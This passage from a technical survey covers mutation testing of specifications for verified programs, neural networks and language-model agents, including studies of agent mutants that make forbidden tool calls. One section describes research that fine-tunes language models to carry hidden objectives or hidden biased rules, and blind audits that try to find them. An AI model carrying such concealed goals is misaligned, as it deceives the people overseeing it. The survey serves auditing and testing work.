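The braking network from the previous section shows how this could work. Its property φ1 requires an output of at least 0.7 for d from 0 to 1. Suppose a tool extends the range to 1.5. The original network still satisfies the property, because its output at d = 1.5 is exactly 0.7. Mutant D, which brakes dangerously late, fails with an output of 0.565. But mutant C also fails, with 0.65, even though its behaviour was acceptably close to the original's. The stricter property is therefore only a suggestion, which the engineer may reject.

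Goldweber and colleagues' tool discards mutated specifications that are no stricter than the original or that make the proof trivial. It then reruns the proof with the rest and reports only the strictest survivors. Goldweber and colleagues prefer mutating the specification to mutating the program because specifications are shorter and a verifier can often compare the strictness of two specifications automatically. Ji and Xu chose to mutate the program because they can then run its tests on each survivor. Changing only the specification would not change the test results.

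IronSpec's main result is ten specification bugs in six verified systems, but mutation gave the first hint of only two. A simple automatic check found five by looking for inputs or outputs that a specification fails to mention. The team found the other three by writing short proofs by hand to see whether the specification handled particular cases as expected. Some mutated specifications that the team counted as false alarms helped raise the suspicions that led to those proofs.

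One of the two bugs that mutation revealed was in daisy-nfsd, a verified file server. Its specification would accept a server that answered every request of certain kinds with an error. The developers confirmed that this was a known issue. The other bug was in a system in which several computers jointly validate Ethereum transactions. Its description of what an attacker can do was too loose.

The tool reported 61 surviving mutations across the 14 specifications in the evaluation, some of which contained deliberate bugs. Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of the mutations to be false alarms. That rate is much lower than the one Amaral and Mendes found, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the tool had already removed many uninformative mutations and some specifications had deliberate bugs for it to find.

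### Machine-learning code and metamorphic relations

The closest work on machine learning uses metamorphic relations as the specification and mutates the code of a learning algorithm. In 2011, Xiaoyuan Xie and colleagues applied this method to two classification algorithms in Weka, an open-source machine-learning library, and reported that the relations killed mutants effectively. In 2018, Anurag Dwarakanath and colleagues found that their relations caught 71% of the faults in the code of two image classifiers, one of them a deep neural network.

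One kind of relation in this work requires predictions to stay the same when a tester reorders the features in the same way in the training and test data. A coding fault that treats one feature differently from the rest can break this relation. But a classifier that ignores its input satisfies the relation, so a high detection rate for coding faults doesn't show that the relations would rule out a badly behaved network.

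A fault in the training code is also closer to a pre-training mutation than to a direct change to trained weights.

### What should carry over to neural networks

No published study appears to grade a formal network specification by running mutated networks against it. DeepGalaxy combined mutated networks with formal properties, but used them to find bugs in verifiers. How well the results for programs apply to networks is therefore a matter of judgement.

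DafnyCert's success with default results should carry over well to neural networks. The equivalent for a classifier is a network that always gives the same answer, and an engineer can make one for each class without training. For ACAS Xu, four of the five such networks satisfy Property 3. The engineer can usually tell from the property whether a network satisfies it, without running a verifier.

In the most common omission that Amaral and Mendes found, list specifications ruled out wrong elements but didn't require the right ones. Property 3 likewise rules out one wrong advisory without requiring a suitable one. An engineer could look for this omission, and for inputs or outputs that no property mentions, before making any mutants.

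Mutation testing of neural network specifications should avoid one source of error, the rejection of a satisfactory mutant because its proof hints are out of date. Network verifiers receive only the network and the property, so there are no programmer-written hints for a mutation to invalidate. A verifier may still time out or contain a bug.

Surviving mutants are likely to be harder to judge for neural networks. Amaral and Mendes spent less than two minutes on each mutant, and they could read the line of code that had changed. An engineer can learn almost nothing from seeing that a network's weight changed from 0.33 to 0.36, so they have to judge the mutant by what the network does.

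Labelled test data could help identify harmful mutants, as the tests did for Diem, but the engineer would have to decide how many new errors, or which kinds, are unacceptable. In Diem, a single failed test was strong evidence of an omission in the specification because the original program passed every test. An ordinary image classifier gets some test images wrong, and many harmless mutants will get a few different ones wrong.

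The biggest difference may be how far the effects of a mutation spread. Changing a line of code often affects only one function or branch, but changing a weight can affect the output on most inputs, including those inside the small region that a property covers. The specification may then kill the mutant for a slight disturbance inside the region, although the mutant's worst behaviour is outside it. The engineer gets a high mutation score and never sees that the specification doesn't cover that behaviour, much as the longer arrays hid the missing check in the quicksort harness.

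To avoid this, the engineer needs mutants that behave like the original wherever the specification applies and badly elsewhere. In the braking network, the second unit is inactive at every permitted distance because its bias is −2. Changing the bias to −0.3 makes the unit active when the obstacle is more than 30 metres away. The mutant behaves identically to the original up to 30 metres, so φ1 cannot detect the change. But at 100 metres, the mutant brakes at 35% of full force, while the original does not brake at all.

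## Mutating language-model agents and their rules

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a search function or a booking system. Its developer writes instructions in plain language and decides which tools the agent may use. Some products combine several agents that hand conversations to one another. The developer usually gets the model from another company, so mutation tools for agents mostly leave its weights unchanged. They instead change the instructions, the tools and the connections between agents, which requires no retraining.

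The specification is normally a list of behavioural rules, such as the earlier example that an assistant must never promise a refund without a manager's approval. No verifier can prove that an agent obeys this rule, so an engineer has to hold sample conversations with each mutant and have a human or model judge them. The same opening message can lead to different conversations, so a mutant "survives" only in the sense that nobody has seen it break the rule. If 300 independent conversations contain no violations, the engineer can be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than 1% of conversations like those.

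A mutant's survival is also harder to interpret. Suppose a mutant promises refunds only to customers who threaten to sue. If no test customer makes that threat, the rule is adequate but the tests need a customer who does. If one does and the judge overlooks the promise, the fault is in the judge. But if the mutant gives store credit to anyone who asks, the rule itself has a gap, because it mentions only refunds. To tell these cases apart, the engineer needs a conversation in which the mutant misbehaves and a careful reader who can say whether the written rule forbids what it did.

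### Faults in multi-agent workflows

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) injects faults into multi-agent systems to grade test suites. One example is a customer-service workflow with three agents. The first receives every request and passes it on, the second looks up answers to common questions, and the third changes seat bookings. The workflow's definition lists which tools each agent may use. It also lists restrictions, such as one that forbids the question-answering agent from changing a seat. The software blocks any call that breaks a restriction.

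Their fourteen operators fall into four families:

| Family | Changes |
|---|---|
| Delegation | Remove a handoff between two agents, redirect it, reverse it or add a new one |
| Tools | Remove an agent's permission to use a tool, redirect it to another tool, make a tool return errors or malformed results, or rename a tool |
| Restrictions | Turn a restriction into a permission, turn a permission into a restriction, or delete a restriction |
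| Agents and instructions | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions or clear an agent's instructions |

The operators produced 1,873 mutants from ten workflows with 49 agents and 47 tools. Kahani and Bagherzadeh limited the number per operator and ran 1,084 of them, which took 29,601 agent runs. Every agent used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the rates may differ for other models.

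They used three kill criteria. The coordination criterion compares which tools, blocked calls and handoffs appear in a run, regardless of order. The outcome criterion compares the order of the steps and whether the agent completed the task or said it could not. Under both, any difference from the original counts as a kill, even if the mutant breaks no rule. The safety criterion is closer to checking a specification, because it kills a mutant only if the mutant makes a tool call that the original workflow forbids.

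To allow for randomness, Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times on the original and took the majority result as the reference. A test kills a mutant if at least two of three runs on the mutant differ from that reference. This reduces false kills but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose the original follows its usual route in 80% of runs. A mutant that behaves identically would depart from that route in at least two of three runs about 10% of the time, and at least one of five such independent tests would kill it 42% of the time. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each mutant only on tests that involve the changed part, which limits the chances of a false kill, but they don't report how often false kills occurred.

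### Why task-success tests miss removed restrictions

The study compared four test suites. The full suite has 403 tests, one for each agent, permitted tool use, handoff and restriction. The 248 restriction tests try to make an agent do something forbidden. The other three suites are smaller and imitate common practice. One covers the parts of the workflow within two handoffs of the first agent, as a developer's quick checks might. Another is a random tenth of the full suite. The third, the task-success suite, checks that a request can reach each agent and that each agent with tools can use one of them.

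| Test suite | Coordination (983 mutants) | Outcome (1,010 mutants) | Forbidden call (177 mutants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's checks | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Task success | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random tenth | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Full suite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full suite's perfect scores hold by construction, because a mutant entered the count only if one of the full suite's tests killed it.

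Deleted restrictions were the hardest faults to detect. Under the outcome criterion, the three smaller suites killed between 19% and 28% of the mutants that the full suite could kill. For example, a task-success test might ask the question-answering agent about baggage and check that it answers, but the agent answers equally well whether or not it is also allowed to change seats. Only a test that asks that agent to change a seat can expose the fault, and the task-success suite has no such test.

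The danger of these deletions is less clear, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh give two conflicting accounts of their effect. In one, deleting a restriction makes the tool available, because the software offers every tool to every agent unless a restriction blocks it. In the other, the agent still can't use the tool until someone adds a permission. The results fit the second account, since none of the 126 mutants with a deleted restriction met the safety criterion. The full suite may have killed many of these mutants only because the original's record showed a blocked call and the mutant's did not.

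Turning a restriction into a permission produced 126 mutants, and 116 of them made a forbidden call under the full suite. So did 61 mutants with a redirected tool. The smaller suites missed between 44% and 60% of these 177 mutants, which appear in the last column of the table. The full suite caught all 177 using the same written restrictions, so the smaller suites missed mutants because of their tests rather than the rules.

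The same data also provide a rough score for the restrictions themselves. The full suite detected changed behaviour in 1,010 mutants, but only 177 of them made a forbidden call, so the list of restrictions would score about 17.5%. Many of the other mutants may be harmless, and random variation may account for some. But a mutant that cuts the handoff to the question-answering agent leaves customers without answers, and a list of forbidden calls cannot rule that out, a weakness it shares with Property 3 of ACAS Xu.

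The full test suite detected no change in outcome for 10 of the 47 mutants made by clearing an agent's instructions. Either the tests never reached a situation where those instructions mattered, or the agent would have behaved the same without them. An engineer therefore can't conclude that a rule works just because the agent obeys it.

### Changes to prompts, models and context

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes twelve operators for finding out whether a test suite would notice that an updated agent had become worse:

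- Four change the prompt by replacing an instruction word with a synonym, reordering instructions, inserting irrelevant text or deleting an instruction.
- Three remove a tool, reorder the list of tools or put misleading information in a tool's description.
- Two replace the language model with a comparable one or an older, weaker one.
- Three shorten the material the agent receives, add irrelevant passages to it or change its order.

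Some of these mutants should survive. Bhardwaj notes that a well-designed agent should tolerate a synonym but react to a missing instruction. If a test kills a mutant that only changes "summarise the document" to "condense the document", the agent may be fragile or the test too strict.

A mutant counts as killed if it changes the test's verdict, has a significantly different pass rate from the original, or shifts the distribution of outputs or steps. The last condition is the easiest to meet and the least connected to a rule. In one of Bhardwaj's experiments, every run passed, but a test that compared features such as tool use and output length detected changes with a reported power of 86%. Nobody had injected a fault, so the result doesn't show that these changes were harmful.

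Bhardwaj also offers a theorem about what a good mutation score guarantees. Let τ be the suite's mutation score, δ the size of a real regression's effect on behaviour, and δ₀ the average effect of one mutation. The theorem puts the probability of detecting the regression at no less than

τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

With a score of 0.8, this is 51% for a regression as large as an average mutation, 76% for one three times as large, and never more than 80%.

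The proof treats the regression as a chain of at least δ/δ₀ mutations and assumes that the suite misses each with probability at most 1 − τ. If the misses are independent, a suite with a score of 0.8 would miss every part of a three-mutation regression only 0.8% of the time. Independence is doubtful, because a suite with no tests involving refunds will miss every refund fault, but the final formula doesn't depend on independence. Even if the suite always caught either all the parts or none of them, it would catch the regression with probability 0.8, which is above the bound.

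One of the theorem's more important assumptions is that the mutation operators can reproduce every real regression. None of Bhardwaj's twelve operators removes a restriction that the software enforces, so the theorem doesn't cover regressions that remove one.

The formula also assumes that the average score applies to each part of the regression. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's study, the task-success suite killed 56.3% of all mutants under the outcome criterion but only 20% of those with a deleted restriction. For a large regression that consists of one deleted restriction, the formula would give a detection rate of nearly 56%. This objection would not apply if the size of a change were measured by frequency, because agents rarely attempt forbidden actions and the deletion would count as small. But the theorem would then guarantee little about rare actions that do serious harm.

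The proof also assumes that a suite that can detect one part of a regression will detect the whole. This assumption can fail for a program's specification, as it did when Ji and Xu's s2n mutant failed verification with one change but passed after a second was added.

Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has validated the coupling assumption for agents at scale. The paper describes 7,605 runs but reports no mutation scores, and its experiments with injected regressions were still in preparation, so the theorem is best read as a list of things to check.

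### Errors by the judge

When a language model decides whether an agent's reply is acceptable, its errors affect the mutation score. Bhardwaj gives the probability of a pass as the probability that the agent is correct multiplied by the probability that the judge is correct. This leaves out bad replies that the judge wrongly accepts. If p is the share of acceptable replies, a the share of good replies the judge rejects, and b the share of bad replies it accepts, the pass rate is

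p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

The invented figures below show how this affects two mutants. The first makes the agent misbehave. The second makes its replies curt without changing its conduct, but the judge wrongly flags the curtness as a violation.

| System | Acceptable replies | Good replies rejected | Bad replies accepted | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 5% | 30% | 91.75% |
| Misbehaving mutant | 60% | 5% | 30% | 69% |
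| Curt mutant | 95% | 25% | 30% | 72.75% |

The judge makes the two mutants look almost equally bad. If the engineer kills any mutant whose pass rate falls by 15 points, the curt mutant is a false kill.

The judge also makes the misbehaving mutant look better than it is. The mutant's true pass rate is 35 percentage points below the original's, but the observed difference is only 22.75. If the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b, which is 0.65 here. With a judge that accepted 90% of bad replies, the pass rates would be 94.75% and 93%, and the misbehaving mutant would almost certainly survive. The engineer might then rewrite a clear rule because of the judge's errors.

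Bhardwaj recommends averaging several verdicts from the judge, which helps with random errors but not if the judge marks down curt replies every time. Where possible, Bhardwaj prefers a fixed check, such as running the code an agent has written. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's safety criterion is another fixed check, because the record of tool calls shows whether a forbidden call succeeded.

Rules that an agent must never do something are especially sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of harmless conversations, it has an 87% chance of reporting at least one violation in a set of 200. The original agent would usually fail too, which would make the comparison with the mutants useless. A person can read the reported conversations and discard the false alarms. Finding violations the judge missed takes longer, because somebody has to read the conversations it approved.

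### Planted behaviours and blind audits

Some AI safety researchers inject faults into a model's weights by fine-tuning it, or training it further, until it has a known unwanted behaviour. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is then try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues organised an exercise of this kind with four teams in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective.

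Human auditors can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor. Each of the benchmark's 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or agreeing with users who are wrong. Each behaviour appears in four models trained in different ways. Sheshadri and colleagues first confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the model it was trained from. This corresponds to checking that a mutant is not equivalent to the original.

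The auditor found the behaviour in about a third of its attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in more than half with the best additional tool. Averaged over the tools, the success rate varied with the training method, from about half for the easiest group of models to just over a fifth for the hardest. Several tools that helped with the easy models made the auditor slightly less successful on the hard ones. A ranking of audit tools based on one way of planting faults may therefore not hold for another.

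Both this benchmark and mutation testing count how many known faults a check detects, but a mutation tool produces hundreds or thousands of mutants, whereas people chose these 14 behaviours by hand. The auditor also has to describe the behaviour, while a test can kill a mutant by failing, without identifying the fault. The auditor gets ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them is right. Wrong guesses aren't penalised, so the success rate doesn't show how often the auditor would raise a false alarm.

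Most importantly for specifications, the auditor looks for anything suspicious instead of applying written rules. A high success rate means that the audit works on these models, but the developer's rules might still permit every behaviour the auditor found.

Fine-tuning can also change more than the researchers intended. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that each followed a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. The models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original model's. Planting the same rules with a different training method repaired much of the damage. One tool for reading a model's internal state tended to become better at recovering the rule in the models whose general abilities improved most. An audit's success rate can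 therefore depend partly on side effects of the training used to plant the rule.

They recommend checking that a model has the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities and otherwise produces natural outputs. They also average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones to reduce side effects. Giving the fine-tuned weights a smaller share weakens both the side effects and the planted behaviour, so the share acts like the strength setting of a mutation operator.

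Engineers could also use planted behaviours to grade written rules. Wang and colleagues built models with biased clinical reasoning, including one that favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. They tested these models on sets of cases that differ only in whether they mention the feature that triggers the bias. An engineer could give a judge the resulting answers and a hospital's rules for its assistant, and ask whether the answers break any rule. A rule that the assistant must be polite and cite its sources would let the biased model survive. A rule that changing the patient's gender must never change the diagnosis would kill it, but would be unsound, because rheumatoid arthritis is more common in women. The hospital would need a rule that specifies how much the patient's gender may affect the diagnosis.

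## Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Engineers grade checks with mutants because they rarely have enough real faults. The argument for doing so has two premises. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that systems are nearly right, so real faults are small. The second, the coupling effect, is that checks that catch small faults also catch larger ones. If both are true, checks that kill mutants should catch real faults. Researchers have tested the premises by comparing mutants with faults that developers found and fixed, but nearly all of this work is about grading tests, not specifications.

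### Real faults in ordinary programs

The first premise looks doubtful if "small" refers to the amount of code involved. Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, note that a mutant usually changes one line, while a real fault often affects several and needs a complex correction. Petrović and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, examined 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. The median bug-fixing change touched 46.5 lines in three files, although this may include more than the correction itself. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, cite an earlier finding that chains of mutations also failed to reproduce most real faults in ordinary programs.

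A mutant doesn't have to resemble a real fault if the tests that catch one also catch the other. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) checked this on 357 faults from five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that differed by one test, where only the second suite detected the fault. They called the fault coupled to mutants if the second suite also killed at least one mutant that the first had missed. This was true of 262 faults, or 73%.

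Some of this coupling arose because the extra test ran more code. When it reached statements that no other test had reached, it killed at least one new mutant in 94% of cases, and 28 on average. When it reached no new statements, it killed at least one new mutant in only 59% of cases, and two on average. The 59% figure is the better guide, because a test that runs previously untested code will kill mutants there whatever fault it was written to catch.

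Just and colleagues inspected the 95 faults that were not coupled to any mutant. They found that stronger versions of existing operators would have helped with 25 and new operators with 7, but they found no suitable operator for the other 63. One of the 25 was in a compiler that looked for the first dot in a name when it needed the last. Only a name with at least two dots reveals this fault. A test with the name "a.b" gives the right answer either way, so it can kill other mutants of that line without revealing the fault.

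Coupling here means that a test that catches the fault also kills a new mutant. A developer needs the reverse, that a test written to kill the mutant will catch the fault. Just and colleagues came closer to testing this, using 35,141 automatically generated test suites. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real fault, and mutation score predicted detection better than the share of statements a suite ran.

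Petrović and colleagues found similar results at Google. They looked for mutants that the existing tests missed in the buggy code but that the tests killed once the developer had fixed the bug, and found at least one for 1,043 of the 1,502 bugs, or about 70%. The existing tests already ran the code, so this coupling doesn't come from tests reaching new code. The researchers also inspected 50 of the uncoupled bugs and concluded that 27 needed a stronger or additional mutation operator. In 2022, Laurent and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger collection of Java faults and, according to Ahmed and colleagues, again found high coupling rates.

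Gay and Salahirad used a stricter standard and got much lower figures. They took 144 faults from the same five Java programs and mutated only the lines that developers had changed to fix them, which gave 32,002 mutants. They called a mutant strongly coupled if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault, for the same reasons. Only 9.92% of the mutants met this standard, and 51.03% of the faults had at least one such mutant. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because a mutant can expose a missing test without behaving like the fault that the test would catch. But it does mean that an engineer shouldn't expect a typical mutant to fail in the same way as a real fault.

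Two other results suggest that how closely injected faults resemble real ones depends on what they are used for and who makes them. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites a study by Patterson and colleagues, who concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults when researchers compare methods of ordering tests. Andrews (2005) found that generated mutants were similar to real faults, but hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. If that also applies to behaviours planted in language models, audits of those models could understate the auditor's ability.

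### Can a trained network be nearly right?

Panichella and Liem (2021) argue in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* that neither premise carries over easily to neural networks. They compare training with test-driven development, where a programmer writes the tests first, then revises the program until it passes. The training algorithm corresponds to the programmer, the trained network to the program, and the labelled training examples to the tests.

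If this comparison is right, a pre-training operator that mislabels examples changes the tests and not the program, so it isn't a mutation in the usual sense. Post-training operators do change the program, but some of their changes, such as duplicating a layer, are faults that a training algorithm would never introduce, because it follows a fixed procedure.

Panichella and Liem also question what "nearly right" means for a network. A correct program passes all its tests, but a network that fits every training example has probably fitted them too closely, and even perfect accuracy on new test data wouldn't guarantee that it behaves as people intend. What counts as "small" is also unclear. Retraining with the same code and data involves no mutation but can produce a very different network, while noise in a few pixels may have no visible effect. Some serious faults aren't small, such as bias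 in how people collect training data, which nobody can see by looking at one example.

Ahmed and Makedonski (2024), in *Exploring the Fundamentals of Mutations in Deep Neural Networks*, instead liken machine learning to formal development, where engineers turn a specification into a program by repeatedly refining it. On this view, it makes sense to inject faults into the training data, the training program or the trained network. But they accept part of the objection, saying that both hypotheses are in doubt because existing methods select mutants by accuracy or error rate and ignore the size of the change.

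The dispute over what counts as a test matters less when an engineer is grading a specification, because the specification is separate from the training data. Mislabelling some stop signs changes the network but not the specification. It is still an open question whether the resulting network resembles one that a real mistake would produce.

DeepCrime partly addresses whether injected faults resemble real ones, because its operators come from faults that developers reported. People write the training program, and they sometimes choose the wrong loss function or learning rate. However, an operator based on a real fault may produce mutants that behave very differently from that fault, so researchers still have to compare the two.

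### A comparison with 86 real faults

Such comparisons are rare because real deep-learning faults are hard to reproduce. Morovati and colleagues managed to reproduce only 3.48% of the GitHub issues and 2.93% of the Stack Overflow posts they examined. Even for faults in published collections, Gunel Jahangirova and colleagues succeeded with only about half. (Ahmed and colleagues put this at 52% in one paper and 54% in another.)

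Ahmed and colleagues began their study of realism with 221 faults from four collections and kept 86. They left out faults that crashed the program, lacked evaluation data or didn't concern classification. The most common kinds were badly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate, and wrong activation functions.

Each fault came with a corrected version, which served as the original network. CleanML, the one collection of data faults, had no definitive corrected data, so the team tried every relevant cleaning method and kept the best-performing result. They then mutated the originals with DeepCrime's 24 pre-training operators and DeepMutation++'s eight post-training operators. Four of DeepCrime's operators didn't apply to any of the networks.

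They trained each original network, each faulty network and each pre-training mutant five times. They created post-training mutants from each trained original under two settings: the first applied the default strength five times, and the second applied five strengths, from 1% of the weights or neurons to all of them. The median number of mutants per fault was 153 for pre-training mutants, but only 30 for post-training mutants under the first setting and 16 under the second.

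An input reveals a mutant in a given run if the original classifies it correctly and the mutant doesn't. The share of runs in which this happens is the input's killing probability for that mutant, M(t). The killing probability for the real fault, F(t), is defined in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues combine the two into two measures, adding over all test inputs t:

coupling strength = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ M(t)

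behavioural similarity = Σ min(M(t), F(t)) / Σ max(M(t), F(t))

Here is an invented example with three test inputs.

| Input | Mutant, M(t) | Real fault, F(t) | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The coupling strength is 1.0/1.2, or 0.83, so most of what reveals the mutant also reveals the fault. The behavioural similarity is 1.0/2.0, or 0.5, because the mutant never fails on input C.

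A mild mutant can have a high coupling strength even if it barely resembles the real fault. If the mutant failed only on input A, and in only one of the five runs, its coupling strength would be the maximum of 1, but its similarity would be 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. Severe faults also inflate coupling strength. If the faulty network got every input wrong in every run, any mutant that broke at least one correct answer would have a coupling strength of 1.

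For each fault, Ahmed and colleagues took the median score of the mutants made with each approach and recorded which approach scored highest.

| Collection | Type of fault | Faults | Pre-training highest on coupling strength | Pre-training highest on similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | Training data | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | Training program | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | Training program | 18 | 8 | 13 |
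| defect4ML | Training program | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| All | | 86 | 56 (65%) | 64 (74%) |

These counts slightly favour pre-training mutants because the team counted all ties in their favour. The statistical tests used the scores themselves, and pre-training mutants were significantly ahead of both post-training settings on both measures (p < 0.001). The effect was medium or large in every comparison. Changing the strength of the post-training mutations made no significant difference.

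Even so, the better mutants did not closely resemble the faults. Most pre-training operators had a median coupling strength above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6, but their median similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25. The best post-training operator, neuron effect block, had a coupling strength of about 0.5, and no post-training operator reached a similarity of 0.2. Operators that add, remove or duplicate whole layers did worst.

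Data faults were the hardest to imitate. In CleanML, where the faults include missing values, outliers and duplicates, similarity stayed below 0.4 for every approach, and no mutant came close to a perfect match. The team concludes that existing operators don't reproduce these faults well. An engineer worried about poor training data therefore can't assume that a pre-training mutant is realistic.

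The operator that removes the validation data has one of the highest coupling strengths, which seems odd because Humbatova and colleagues had found that removing this data never made a detectable difference. When the team prepared TensorMutation, the same operator left the weights unchanged in 13 of the 17 networks where it applied. It may have scored high on coupling strength partly because that measure favors mild mutants, and it ranked only in the middle on similarity.

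Ahmed and colleagues examined the faults where post-training mutants did better. They argue that most aren't real exceptions, because the best individual pre-training mutants still matched or beat the best post-training ones. But there were several times as many pre-training mutants, which weakens this argument, because the best of 153 will usually beat the best of 16 even if the two groups are equally good. In other cases, accuracy was too crude a measure to show a difference. One network had only 20 training examples, and every pre-training mutant classified its data perfectly while the faulty network scored about 0.6.

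DeepMutation++ keeps only mutants with at least 90% of the original network's accuracy, which may also explain part of the gap. Suppose the original classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and a real fault breaks 600 of those answers. A mutant that corrects none of the original's errors can break at most 95 and still pass the filter, so its similarity to the fault cannot exceed 95/600, or about 0.16. But the filter can't explain the lead in coupling strength, because that measure doesn't penalise mild mutants.

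The study is a fair test of the coupling effect in one respect, because each DeepCrime mutant has a single change, while faults in DeepFD and DeepLocalize often combine several mistakes. Many of the inputs that killed the simple mutants also exposed these more complex faults. However, the study covers only reproducible faults in classification networks written with one family of tools.

### Predicting what retraining would do

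If pre-training mutants are more realistic, a way to imitate them with little computation would be useful. With TensorMutation, the same three researchers try to predict how a pre-training mutation would change a network's weights, without retraining the network.

The tool treats the trained network as a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose links are weights. A second network, a graph neural network, takes this graph and a requested mutation, such as lowering the learning rate to a given value. It passes information between connected neurons in two rounds, then outputs a change for every weight and bias. The tool adds these changes to the original values to make the mutant. If the request is to remove or replace an activation function, the tool also makes that change directly.

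To train the graph network, Ahmed and colleagues applied 11 DeepCrime operators to 71 small classifiers, producing 25,252 pairs of an original network and its retrained mutant. Both networks in a pair started from the same random seed, so neurons in the same position corresponded to each other. Otherwise, two networks with the same neurons in a different order would have appeared to differ because of the mutation. The graph network learned to match the mutant's outputs and the direction in which its weights had moved.

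The team set aside nine classifiers, with 3,637 pairs, to test the predictions. The predicted changes pointed only roughly in the right direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.227, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The typical error in the weights was about 3% larger than if the tool had predicted no change. The mutants' behaviour had a median similarity of 0.232 to that of the DeepCrime mutants they were meant to reproduce.

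As a control, the researchers made random changes of the same size as the predicted ones. These had a median similarity of 0.126. TensorMutation did better than the control on only five of the nine classifiers, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.652).

They then compared the mutants with 12 real faults. The p-values below are adjusted for the three comparisons.

| Mutants | Median similarity to the real fault | Faults where TensorMutation was better / worse / tied | Adjusted p |
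|---|---|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 | | |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 | 8 / 2 / 2 | 0.322 |
| Random changes of equal size | 0.117 | 9 / 1 / 2 | 0.168 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 | 9 / 1 / 2 | 0.018 |

Only the difference from DeepMutation++ was significant. The evidence comes from ten faults, because all four approaches scored zero on the other two. One of those had seven test inputs, and the other had 200 test inputs but only two different ones. DeepMutation++ also used its 90% accuracy filter here, which may have lowered its scores.

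TensorMutation had a higher median than DeepCrime, which is surprising because it learned from DeepCrime's mutants. The researchers think the severity of the mutants partly explains this. On four of the five defect4ML faults they analysed, the real fault broke roughly 4 to 120 times as many correct answers as DeepCrime's mutants did. On one of them, DeepCrime's similarity was 0.008, the highest score such mild mutants could have reached. TensorMutation's mutants were usually more damaging, which brought them closer to severe faults, although the researchers had not designed it to do this.

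The researchers suggest that severe faults may be common in these collections because developers are more likely to notice and report them. The collections may therefore leave out the milder faults that a specification would be most useful for catching, since developers don't need a formal property to discover that a network's accuracy has collapsed.

The results for random changes suggest that similarity may not indicate the same kind of fault. Inputs that the original network only just classifies correctly are likely to fail first, whatever has damaged the network, so two networks with different kinds of fault could fail on many of the same inputs. TensorMutation's higher median suggests that the direction of a change matters too, but ten faults are too few to be sure either way.

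Anyone who claims a new operator is realistic should therefore compare it with random changes of the same size, as the researchers recommend. They also propose making DeepCrime's weight changes larger or smaller while keeping their direction, which would help separate the effects of a fault's severity from those of its type. For now, an engineer for whom retraining is impractical should at least try changes of several sizes. Random changes aren't a ready-made replacement for TensorMutation, because the graph network determined their size in this experiment.

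Realistic mutants are not always the most useful. A mutant that is hard to kill can show that a set of tests is weak even if no developer would make the mistake it represents. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the two qualities are largely independent.

### From test inputs to properties

All of this evidence on networks comes from measuring coupling with labelled test inputs rather than violated properties, and the two methods can give different results. A classifier that gives every image the same class fails on most labelled images but can satisfy local robustness. Another faulty network might violate a property only on inputs missing from the test data.

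Replacing each test input with a property could adapt the formulas to specifications. The killing probability would be the share of runs in which the original network satisfies the property and the altered one violates it. If a mutant violated only the first of two properties in all five runs, and the network with the real fault violated only the second, their coupling strength would be 0, even if both networks misclassified the same test images.

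No published study appears to have measured coupling this way for neural networks. With ten properties and 153 mutants trained five times each, a verifier would have to check 7,650 combinations to measure it for a single fault. At 3.6 minutes each, as in the 2026 verification competition, this would take about 19 days. Researchers would also have to write the properties and confirm that the corrected networks satisfy them.

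The studies of program specifications don't settle the question either. Amaral and Mendes, for example, used mutants to find requirements missing from specifications, but they didn't measure whether adding those requirements would catch the mistakes developers later make.

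## What a mutation score can and cannot guarantee

Some conclusions from mutation testing hold whether or not the mutants resemble real faults. The most certain comes from a single surviving mutant with a witness, which shows that the specification allows two behaviours. For example, when an obstacle is 30 metres away, φ1 allows the braking network to brake at 0.4 and mutant D to brake at 0.13.

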